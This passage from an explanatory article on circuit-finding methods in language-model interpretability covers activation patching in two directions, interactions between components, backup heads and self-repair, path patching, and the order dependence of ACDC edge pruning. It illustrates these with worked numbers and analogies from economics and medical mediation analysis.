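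Li and Subramani similarly found that the choice between two scoring methods affected the circuit more than the task did. Circuits that the two methods produced for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while circuits that one of the methods produced for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

Some of this variation is harmless. When Makou and colleagues repeated their search on tokens of similar frequency, the circuits again had different connections but performed the same computation.

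### Twelve neurons that pass every test but one

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives a clear example of a conclusion that depends on the replacement value. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal most reduced the margin, which is the logit of the right option minus that of the wrong one. Setting all 12 to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it.

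The group passed other checks too. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets and found that the neurons' effects added up almost perfectly. The pattern was nearly identical when the questions were reworded, and the same neurons cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions. Because the effects add up, every order of zeroing the neurons would divide the 27% in nearly the same way, so an analyst who checked only the orderings would find nothing wrong.

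Yavuz then swapped in the values the 12 neurons had taken on other capital questions, and the margin barely changed. The result was the same whether the values came from a question with the same correct letter, a question with the opposite one, or an average over other questions. The neurons' outputs hardly vary. The typical neuron's output had a magnitude of 2.53 and differed from its mean on the other questions by only 0.12. If each unit of output had the same effect on the margin, a swap would change the margin about 5% as much as zeroing would.

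The experiment supports the claim that the model relies on these neurons staying near their usual values, but not the claim that they carry information about Paris or Stockholm. Comparing with random neurons cannot distinguish the two claims, so Yavuz recommends adding a control that uses values from other questions. The study is small and covers one small model. In Yavuz's second study, on questions that need two steps of reasoning, values from other questions did disrupt the answer.

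### Parts that cannot move alone

Zeroing a neuron that always outputs about 2.5 puts the network in a state that ordinary prompts do not produce. Economists have a similar problem with factors that are tied together. A sector's value added is its output minus its purchases from other sectors and abroad, and the usual formula makes it a product of three factors:

value added = *c* × *L* × *f*

Here *c* is value added per unit of output, *L* is the Leontief inverse and *f* is final demand. Analysts usually change *L*, which depends on what each sector buys, while holding *c* fixed. But if a bakery's purchases fall from 60% to 50% of its revenue, its value added must rise from 40% to 50%, so changing only the purchases leaves 10% of the revenue unaccounted for.

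Dietzenbacher and Los call this a "nonsensical situation" in *Structural Decomposition Analyses with Dependent Determinants* (2000). They change the tied factors together instead. When the value-added share rises, all purchases shrink in proportion, and a separate term covers changes in the mix of purchases.

For Dutch growth between 1972 and 1986, the usual method put the contribution of value added per unit of output at −19.9%, and the new method put it at −2.0%. The six orderings of the usual method gave values from −24.0% to −15.9%, so even the full range did not include the new result. In mining, the contribution was −19.2% under the usual method and 61.9% under the new one.

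Dietzenbacher and Los tested the methods on a case with a known answer. They adjusted the data so that purchases and value added sum to one in each sector. National value added then equals final demand, so demand must explain all of the growth. The usual method attributed −19.9% and 19.8% to the other two factors, while the new one attributed zero to both.

This dependence means the factors can't change separately, unlike the baker's price and quantity, which interact but can each change alone. Averaging over orderings of dependent factors therefore only averages over impossible cases.

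A network will produce an output for any combination of neuron values, but that output may not reveal anything about how the model normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose that on real prompts two neurons' values always lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible, but taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. With enough swaps, this happens for every shape except a box aligned with the axes, where each neuron can take any of its values regardless of the others. Grant and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention on trained models shift values away from natural ones.

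Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on real prompts and that happens to give the expected answer. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways of this kind in four language models, so they knew which interventions worked through them. Two common measures of distance from natural values identified these cases poorly. On a pronoun task, the measures did worse than guessing because the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural values.

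Liu and Chen had more success by forcing later neurons back into their normal ranges and checking how much of the effect disappeared. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one specialised search on subject–verb agreement. The problem may therefore be rare in ordinary patching, but the check can miss cases where each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

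### What to write down first

Yavuz recorded definitions and decision rules before each step and listed the later changes. In the pilot, for example, a group of neurons counted as effective if it removed half the margin, but no subset did, so Yavuz had to choose a new threshold. Without the record, readers could not tell which rules came before the results. For the name task, a researcher could write down the following before the first experiment:

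- **Claim:** these heads select which name to output, given that a name is due.
- **Prompts:** the templates, the order of the names, the number of prompts, and whether the set includes ones that the model gets wrong.
- **Contrast:** the same sentences with three unrelated names and the same number of tokens.
- **Replacement value:** the mean at each position over a stated number of contrasting prompts, with values from single prompts as a second test.
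- **Units:** whole heads or single connections, the token positions, and whether the MLPs stay in place.
- **Measure:** the difference between the two names' logits, averaged over prompts before dividing by the full model's average.
- **Tied parts:** any components whose outputs always vary together, and whether to patch them as a group.
- **Controls:** a random set of heads of the same size, and the chosen heads with values from prompts that have a different answer.
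- **Stability:** the number of bootstrap samples, the search settings to vary, and the overlap and accuracy to report for each.

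## Patching one component in two directions

After settling on the prompts, replacement values and output measure, a researcher still has to choose which prompt to run and which to copy values from. In the noising direction, the model runs on the original prompt, but one component gets its value from the contrasting prompt. The noising effect is the resulting fall in the output measure. In the denoising direction, the model runs on the contrasting prompt, but the component gets its value from the original prompt. The denoising effect is the amount the output measure recovers. One head in the name task has a noising effect of 0.294 and a denoising effect of 2.575, and the difference is exactly the interaction between that head and the rest of the model.

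### The four runs

Take an attention head as one part of the model and everything that gets past it as the other. This other part, the bypass, consists of the residual stream entering the head's layer and the outputs of the other heads in that layer. Each part can carry its value from either prompt, which makes four possible runs. The later layers respond normally in all of them. With invented scores:

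| | Bypass from contrasting prompt | Bypass from original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Head from contrasting prompt | 0 | 2 |
| Head from original prompt | 1 | 4 |

The 0 and the 4 are the model's ordinary scores on the two prompts. The 1 comes from the denoising run and the 2 from the noising run, so:

- denoising effect = 1 − 0 = 1
- noising effect = 4 − 2 = 2
- noising effect − denoising effect = 4 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 1

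The last line is the formula for the interaction in the bread example. The two effects also correspond to the two orders in which a two-part decomposition can switch its parts. An analyst going from the contrasting prompt to the original can switch the head first, which gives the head 1 and the bypass 3, or switch the bypass first, which gives each of them 2. Denoising measures the head's effect when it is switched first, and noising measures its effect when it is switched last.

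Neither effect passes the economists' time-reversal test, which here requires that swapping the two prompts change only the effect's sign. The swap turns noising into denoising and vice versa, so the head's noising effect goes from 2 to −1 and its denoising effect from 1 to −2.

Papers use several names for these quantities, taken from mediation analysis, the statistical study of effects that pass through an intermediate variable. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) matches these names to the two effects in a footnote. The denoising effect is the "pure indirect effect", and the noising effect is what the statistician Tyler VanderWeele called the "total indirect effect". "Natural indirect effect" can mean either one, because Judea Pearl defined it as the denoising effect but many papers on patching use it for the noising effect.

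### A backup and a joint requirement

Two toy models show how far the effects can diverge. In both, components A and B are 0 on the contrasting prompt and 1 on the original. The first model produces the answer if either component is 1, so each is a backup for the other, while the second requires both to be 1.

| A | B | Output if either suffices | Output if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
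| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When B is a backup for A, noising A leaves the output at 1 because B still works, while denoising A raises the output from 0 to 1. The noising effect is therefore 0, the denoising effect is 1 and the interaction is −1. When the output requires both A and B, noising A lowers the output from 1 to 0, but denoising A without B leaves it at 0. The noising effect is then 1, the denoising effect is 0 and the interaction is 1. Averaging the two directions gives A an effect of one half in both models, so the average doesn't distinguish them.

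Heimersheim and Nanda use these cases to explain the two directions, although their passage on backups twice prints "denoising" where the argument requires "noising". They also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together by raising the score of "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its saved value already includes the results of the earlier steps. A component that restores the behaviour on its own may therefore be only the last step of the circuit.

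*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends the argument to networks built from backups, joint requirements and simple sums. According to the paper, noising recovers joint requirements completely but not backups, denoising does the reverse, and both methods recover sums. The smallest circuit that preserves the behaviour needs every connection of a joint requirement but only one connection from each set of backups.

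### When the two rankings agree

The interaction depends on how far the two parts move and how strongly the later computation curves. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derived their bound on it from an exact formula, which also works for the bread shop. Let *s* and *t* run from 0 to 1 as the price and the quantity move from their old to their new values. Revenue is then (2 + *s*) × (10 + 10*t*). Its mixed second derivative, which measures how much the effect of the price grows as the quantity grows, is 10 everywhere, and 10 is the interaction. In a transformer this derivative varies, but its average over all combinations of *s* and *t* still equals the interaction:

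interaction = (change in component)ᵀ × *H* × (change in bypass)

Here *H* is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream.

To see how much this matters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by its noising effect and again by its denoising effect. A rank correlation of 1 means the two lists have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

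| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Name task | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Later year | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Name task | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Name task | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
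| Later year | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the later-year task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The disagreement is worse in the larger GPT-2 models on both this task and the name task.

Researchers could easily miss the problem when they compared nearly identical prompts. In 2020, Vig and colleagues applied mediation analysis to gender bias in language models, using prompts that differed by a single pronoun. They found that the two effects were about equal and assumed there was no interaction.

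Very similar prompts change what the experiment tests, so using them does not solve the problem. When the two names trade places, none of the four induction heads is in the top 26 of the noising ranking, although one of them ranks second with three unrelated names. The two rankings agree better when the names are swapped partly because the experiment no longer tests how the model detects repetition.

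Compiled test models can also make patching look more reliable than it is. Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, gives each program variable its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. The effects of a component and its bypass then add, unless a later operation combines them, for example by comparing two counts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs from a benchmark and found practically no interaction in 99 of them. A search method can therefore do very well on these models without having to handle the interactions that occur in trained ones.

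### The heads that each ranking misses

The name task, with three unrelated names as the contrast, shows which heads each ranking misses. The table gives averages over 1,000 prompt pairs, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
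| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

The name movers resemble the backup case. On the contrasting prompt, nothing else in the model favours "Mary", so restoring L9H9 raises the score a lot. On the original prompt, other heads also favour "Mary", so the score drops only a little without L9H9. L9H6 is an extreme example, ranking second by denoising and third from last by noising.

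The S-inhibition, induction and previous-token heads, which process the repeated name, resemble the joint requirement. Restoring one of these heads on a prompt about three other people has almost no effect, because the heads that use its signal select between Mary and John, and neither name is in that prompt. Removing one of them on the original prompt breaks the chain that the heads form.

The noising ranking has 19 of the circuit's 26 heads in its top 26, and the denoising ranking has 14. Together, the two top 26s include 23 of the circuit's heads. The other three, L11H2 and the two negative name movers, lower the score, so they rank at the bottom of both lists. Ranking by absolute effect size would bring them into the top 26.

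These averages conceal a lot of variation. For 22 of the 26 heads, the denoising effect varied between prompts by more than its mean. A single interaction figure also doesn't show which other heads are involved. L4H11 and the negative name mover L10H7 both have a positive interaction with the rest of the model, but removing the S-inhibition head L8H6 makes L4H11 less useful, while it halves the harm that L10H7 does, from 1.25 to 0.62.

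### Removing more heads can do less damage

Researchers usually patch heads one at a time to find a circuit but test it by patching many together. The four-run table works for groups as well. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the 26 heads in the circuit, the 118 heads outside it, or both, with their values from the three-name prompt:

| Heads replaced | Fall in the score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
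| The 118 outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

Replacing every head does less damage than replacing only the circuit, and this held for 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts. When the circuit is intact, the heads outside it help, and replacing them lowers performance by 1.44. When the circuit has been replaced, the outside heads favour the wrong name, so replacing them too raises performance by about 1.08. The interaction between the two groups is −2.52, which is larger in magnitude than the outside heads' effect in either case.

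A faithfulness test replaces the outside heads while the circuit is intact, so it measures only the 1.44, not the harm the same heads do when the circuit fails.

The effect of replacing a group is the sum of the members' separate noising effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. For 26 heads, that makes about 67 million interaction terms. The interaction can be substantial even between two components. In the later-year task, replacing the MLP in layer 1 lowers the score by 0.374, and replacing the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Replacing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other, so measuring them separately understates their combined effect.

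### Backup heads and self-repair

Self-repair happens when later parts of a model make up for a component that an experimenter has removed. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

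Some self-repair needs no backup component. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, an operation called layer normalisation. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which the removed head supplied 0.5, and the remaining 14.5 grows by 2% to 14.79. The logit then falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may explain about 30% of the self-repair they measured. They traced another part to small sets of neurons that normally erase some of a head's output and stop when the head is removed.

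In the name task, by contrast, the backup heads do take over. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the name movers lowered the score only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backups at their values from the intact model, the score fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups had been keeping the score up.

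Removing a completely dormant backup head from the intact model changes nothing, and neither does removing an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues prove that even a head's activation and the slope of the output with respect to it may not distinguish the two. They instead measure each head's effect with and without the name movers, and rank heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure was 40% when they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method responds to the loss of the name movers in particular and not to damage in general.

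But the researcher has to know the primary heads before using this method. The method also worked less well elsewhere. In twelve tests on several mechanisms, the growth in a head's effect had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair the head did.

Denoising is a simpler way to find candidates, because it tests each head without the others' contributions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found seven of the eight backups in the top 26 heads by denoising, compared with four by noising. But denoising does not show which of these heads change their behaviour when the name movers fail. Three of the four backups that act most like name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are there. Wang and colleagues chose the eight using a cut-off they called arbitrary, so a mixed group is not surprising.

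The word "backup" suggests a head that waits until something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that the compensating parts are active all along and normally pull against the component they appear to replace. They tested this on judgements of whether a statement is true or false. In each of four models they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's verdict. They then moved those neurons' signal in steps from its normal strength (1) through neutral (0) to the value for the opposite verdict (−1), and measured what later units contributed at each step. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

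contribution = constant + slope × strength of the signal

A unit with a constant of 1 and a slope of −2 contributes −1 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is neutral and 3 when it is reversed. The unit follows the same rule in all three cases, but an experimenter who sees only the intact and neutral cases would conclude that a backup had switched on.

Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 52 had a reliably negative slope and 16 a positive one. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths well. In the name task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed such a line, all with negative slopes. Two of Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results look similar. Removing the name movers changes the noising effect of L11H2 from −0.36 to 0.24, and that of L10H7 from −1.25 to 0.27. But two measurements per head can't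 show that the effect follows a straight line, and Ahmad and colleagues' main evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer.

If the account is right, it removes a puzzle raised by *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which found that knocking out one attention layer made another increase its effect. The paper called this surprising because a model never loses a layer in normal use, so the spare capacity looks like a waste of parameters. But a unit that always counteracts another is active in normal use, so it isn't spare capacity.

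### Keeping the interaction or removing it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues think researchers should measure the interaction and keep it. Its sign and size help to distinguish heads that duplicate one another from heads that depend on one another, and a large value is a sign that a head's score holds only for particular prompts. This view comes from medicine. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) object to treating the interaction as a statistical nuisance. Acid reflux can inflame the gullet and so lead to cancer, but in their simplified example the inflammation heals if the reflux stops. Radiation can damage the gonads and cause infertility even after the exposure ends. Both causes act entirely through the damage they do, but the interaction accounts for the whole effect of the reflux and none of the effect of the radiation.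 A doctor needs to know which case applies to decide whether removing the cause can still help.

But a researcher who wants to know which heads normally write "Mary" needs a score that redundancy doesn't distort. *Slaying the Hydra*, published four months later with the same first author, describes single-head noising scores as "systematically distorted" by interactions. As groups, the name movers have a noising effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74, which suggests that the backups matter more. The paper corrects the scores by holding some later components at their original values so they cannot compensate. The name movers then score 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

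Holding later heads fixed can also make an interaction almost disappear. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish* tests whether a name mover's effect changes when an S-inhibition head changes. Patching only the S-inhibition head makes the name mover recompute its output, so the test adds two runs. One changes the S-inhibition head while holding the name mover at its original value, and the other sets both heads to chosen values. In GPT-2 small, the interaction was typically 2.6% of the name mover's usual effect, although the largest value in a typical experiment reached 17%. It was also small on 24 new prompts. The later layers therefore combine the two heads' outputs almost additively. But the test deliberately excludes the main way S-inhibition heads work, which is by changing what the name movers write.

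The corrected scores describe a model that cannot compensate, unlike the real one. They suit a claim about which heads normally produce a behaviour. To show that disabling certain heads would stop the behaviour, a researcher has to remove those heads together and let everything else respond. Holding later heads fixed also does not reliably improve a search for circuits. When *Slaying the Hydra* averaged scores over many sets of heads, holding all eligible later heads fixed made the resulting circuits worse on all three of its measures in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to the task, but they preserved less of the behaviour, and removing them damaged the behaviour less.

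## Patching paths and edges

Patching a head changes everything that later components compute from it. The noising effect of an S-inhibition head, for example, includes its influence on the name movers, the backups and the MLPs. Path patching tests narrower claims, such as that the head works by redirecting the name movers' attention, by changing what travels along some routes through the network while holding the other routes fixed. But routes can interact just as components do, so each route's share of the effect depends on the state of the others.

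### One sender and one receiver

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for the name task. Suppose the sender is an S-inhibition head and the receiver is a name mover's query, the vector that determines where the head attends. Measuring the effect of one on the other takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every head's output.
2. Do the same on the contrasting prompt.
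3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the contrasting prompt. Hold every other head at its original value, so that the change reaches the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs. Save the query that the receiver computes.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the saved query in the receiver, and let everything after it recompute. The fall in the score is the effect.

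*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers find a whole circuit by working backwards from the logits. The logits are the first receiver, and every head is a possible sender. Heads with a large enough effect become the next receivers, and the search moves to earlier layers. In the paper's automatic version, a head's effect must exceed the average by a set number of standard deviations, from 1 to 2.5. A head just below the cut-off never becomes a receiver, so the search can miss earlier heads that act only through it. On a task of completing Python documentation, a pruning method found a circuit that left out some of the heads in the path-patching circuit and performed better. Andersen and colleagues conclude that the path-patching circuit may not be unique.

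### A separate input for each path

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Their example is a network with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, which each add their output to the stream:

output = *x* + *f*₀(*x*) + *f*₁(*x* + *f*₀(*x*))

The input *x* can reach the output directly, through either layer alone, or through both. To change it on one path only, they rewrite the network as a tree. Wherever a value goes to several places, they copy the part of the network that computes it, until every path has its own copy of the input:

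output = *x*₀ + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *f*₁(*x*₂ + *f*₀(*x*₃))

When all four copies are equal, this is the original network. To test whether a path matters, the researcher gives that path's copy the contrasting input and leaves the other copies unchanged.

Suppose *x* is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one, *f*₀ doubles its input, and *f*₁ squares its input. The output is then 1 + 2 + 3² = 12 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. Patching the path through both layers sets *x*₃ to 0. The second layer then receives 1 + 0 and outputs 1, but the direct connection from *f*₀ to the output still carries 2. The output is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so this path has a noising effect of 8.

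| Path | Noising effect | Denoising effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input → output | 1 | 1 |
| Input → *f*₀ → output | 2 | 2 |
| Input → *f*₁ → output | 5 | 1 |
| Input → *f*₀ → *f*₁ → output | 8 | 4 |
| Sum | 16 | 8 |

Neither column adds up to 12. The two paths into *f*₁ have an interaction of 4, which the noising column counts twice and the denoising column leaves out.

Medical statisticians have the same problem. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2015) studies how heavy drinking affects blood pressure through body mass index and a liver enzyme. If body mass index can also affect the enzyme, there are again four paths. Each path's effect has eight versions, because each of the other three paths can be in either of two states. Choosing one version for each path gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sums. In general, only 24 of these equal the total effect,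 one for each of the 4! orders in which an analyst can switch the paths. A third intermediate variable gives eight paths and 8! = 40,320 exact decompositions.

In a network built like the example, each extra layer doubles the number of paths. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them all, then go through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 routes through each layer and 26¹², or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶, through all twelve, even without distinguishing token positions.

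Researchers test a claim about a set of paths instead of measuring every path. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give all the supposedly unimportant paths the same contrasting prompt, which lets the software compute shared values only once. Using the same prompt also avoids some artificial mixtures. If three components do the same calculation and a later component averages their outputs, giving each of the three a different contrasting prompt could produce an average that no single prompt would produce.

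### Testing a standard explanation

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test a well-known account of induction, the continuation of a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model should predict "athan". In this account, an early head marks each token with the token before it. A later induction head then finds the token marked with the current token and copies it.

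The test used a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. A score of 100% means matching the full model's loss on every example, and 0% means doing no better than a claim that the paths through the induction heads are unimportant. The standard account scored 28.2%. Adding paths through early heads that attend to their own position raised the score to 48.6%, and letting the heads match several preceding tokens raised it to 55.2%. One induction head also seemed to make any word that had already appeared more likely. Adding the paths for this raised the score to 73.5%.

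The standard account was therefore incomplete even for this small model. A perfect score would not prove completeness, because one of two identical circuits can pass both this test and a faithfulness test on its own.

### The recanting witness

A path patch measures what statisticians call a path-specific effect. This is the change in an outcome when the cause takes its new value along the chosen paths and keeps its baseline value along all others. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows when experiments can measure such effects.

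Avin and colleagues give the example of AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. It can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and all three affect survival. A researcher might want the effect of AZT without the part that acts through the antibiotics. The patient's pneumonia would then have to affect survival directly as it would with AZT, but affect the antibiotics as it would without AZT. Avin and colleagues call a variable like pneumonia a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. The cause reaches such a variable along a chosen path, and the variable leads to the outcome along both a chosen path and an excluded one.

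In general, no experiment can measure a path-specific effect with a recanting witness. Suppose a third of patients get pneumonia without AZT and two thirds get it with AZT. The drug may cause pneumonia in a third of patients and make no difference to the rest. Or it may cause pneumonia in two thirds and prevent it in the remaining third. A trial would give the same figures in both cases, because no patient can be observed both with and without the drug, but the path-specific effect can differ. Avin and colleagues prove their result with a pair of models like these. They note that the problem disappears in linear models, where the effects of separate paths add.

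Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream in a transformer creates a recanting witness for every component. The stream entering a layer feeds each head and also bypasses it, so when a researcher patches a head, the earlier values inside the head differ from those outside it. In the two-layer example, *f*₀ sends 0 to *f*₁ but 2 to the output.

Unlike a patient, a network can run on both prompts. A researcher can save every value and combine the values in any way, so every path-specific effect is computable. The difficulty is deciding which effect answers the question. For the path through both layers, the researcher has to choose between the noising effect of 8 and the denoising effect of 4.

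### Changing an edge changes many paths

Many circuit searches patch edges. The receiving component recomputes its output and sends it to all later components, so patching an edge changes every path that contains it. In the two-layer example, the edge from the input to *f*₀ lies on two paths, and patching it lowers the output by 10. In GPT-2 small, an edge from a head in the first layer to a head in the second lies on about 280 trillion paths.

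Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (short for Isolating Path Effects), try to change one path at a time. They start with the change in the first component's output and pass only that change along the path. At each component they compute:

change in output = *f*(original input + incoming change) − *f*(original input)

The last change is added to the stream just before the logits. For the path through both layers of the example, *f*₀ changes by −2, so *f*₁ falls from 3² to 1², a change of −8. The other paths do not receive the altered values.

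This solves the problem of shared edges, but the result still depends on the order in which paths are switched. The result of −8 is the path's noising effect with its sign reversed, because every other path stays on the original prompt. If the other path into *f*₁ had switched to the contrasting prompt first, the result would have been −4.

There are too many paths to test them all, so the search starts at the logits and extends a partial path backwards only if its effect exceeds a threshold. Brunello and colleagues assume that a complete path contributes no more than the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail if effects cancel. For example, if a partial path has two extensions with effects of 3 and −3, it scores 0 and the search drops both.

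On the name task, the method found 97.5% of the components in the known GPT-2 circuit but 47.6% of its edges. These percentages do not count the extra components or edges it found outside that circuit, and a lower threshold adds more of both. Brunello and colleagues also entered the method in a public benchmark. In each cell below, the first number is the circuit's performance ratio (higher is better) and the second is its distance from the full model's behaviour (lower is better).

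| Method | GPT-2, name task | Qwen2.5, name task | Qwen2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single paths, contrasting values | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |
| Single paths, removed | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| Edge patching, contrasting values | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| Random edges | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |

With contrasting values, the method nearly matched edge patching on GPT-2 but was only somewhat better than random on Qwen2.5. Brunello and colleagues suspect that it found too few edges in the deeper model, where the search repeatedly reaches the same edges through different paths. The benchmark is also an awkward test of their idea because it accepts only edge scores. They had to give each edge the sum of its paths' scores, which mixes the effects they had separated.

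Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, separate paths by splitting up the MLPs. An MLP receives the sum of the attention output and the earlier stream, and they write its output as three terms:

MLP(attention + stream) = MLP(attention) + MLP(stream) + compensation

In the squaring-layer example, the output splits into 3² = 2² + 1² + 4. Removing one path leaves the others unchanged only because the interaction of 4 is in the compensation term, which belongs to no path. Removing the few hundred paths identified for a skill, such as induction, stopped the model from giving its original answer in almost all samples, while removing 500 random paths had much less effect. The identified paths therefore matter for the skill, but their separate contributions don't account for the whole effect.

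### Pruning edges in a different order

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which starts with the whole network and removes edges one at a time. It visits the components from output to input. For each incoming edge, it substitutes the value from the contrasting prompt and measures how much further the predictions move from the full model's. If the increase is below a threshold, it removes the edge and never reconsiders the removal. The algorithm is therefore greedy, and its later decisions depend on earlier ones.

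Suppose three edges, A, B and C, lead into one component. The model gives the right answer if A is intact or if B and C are both intact.

| Edge visited first | What the algorithm does | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A | Removes A, because B and C still work; then has to keep both | B and C |
| B or C | Removes it, because A still works; then keeps A and removes the third edge | A |

Two of the six orders give a circuit with two edges, and the other four give a circuit with one edge. The two circuits share no edges, yet both reproduce the answer, and neither works if any of its edges is removed.

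The order in which ACDC tests edges matters here because the edges interact. If their effects added, removing an edge would do the same damage at any point, and ACDC would return the same circuit in every order. Order can still matter for additive effects if a search limits the total damage. With a limit of 5 and three edges whose removal does damage of 2, 3 and 4, the search could remove the first two, but if it removed the third first, it would have to keep the others. ACDC limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so many removals just below the threshold can add up to a large loss.

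Conmy and colleagues treat ACDC's visiting order as a setting. By default, ACDC visits later layers first and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads first. On induction in a two-layer model, visiting each layer's heads in increasing order gave better results. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, so the circuit partly depended on something that has no role in the computation. They also built a tiny transformer in which either of two heads was enough, and ACDC removed the one it visited first and kept the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), which compares ACDC with a different method, also reports that the choice between reverse, random and numbered order significantly affects how well ACDC identifies circuits.

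The results are still not arbitrary. On the later-year task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The method is also still in use. Makou and colleagues chose it over faster gradient-based scores because its circuits kept more of the model's accuracy at the same size. Its circuits kept 79–99%, compared with 2–15% for the gradient method in models above 160 million parameters.

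*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proposes combining ACDC's results from the noising and denoising directions to remedy missed backups. Another remedy is to vary the pruning order. The search method in *LAWFUL* (2026) builds up a circuit, prunes it in eight random orders and keeps the smallest result. In the three-edge example, eight random orders would miss the one-edge circuit only about once in 6,600 attempts. But *LAWFUL* guarantees only that no single component the search has just added can be removed, not that the circuit is the smallest possible. For example, neither edge can be removed from the circuit of B and C, even though A alone would be enough.

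Keeping only the smallest circuit also discards the evidence that B and C are enough without A. Reporting the circuits from all the orders shows that no edge appears in every circuit, so none of the three is necessary.

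## Reading an attribution graph

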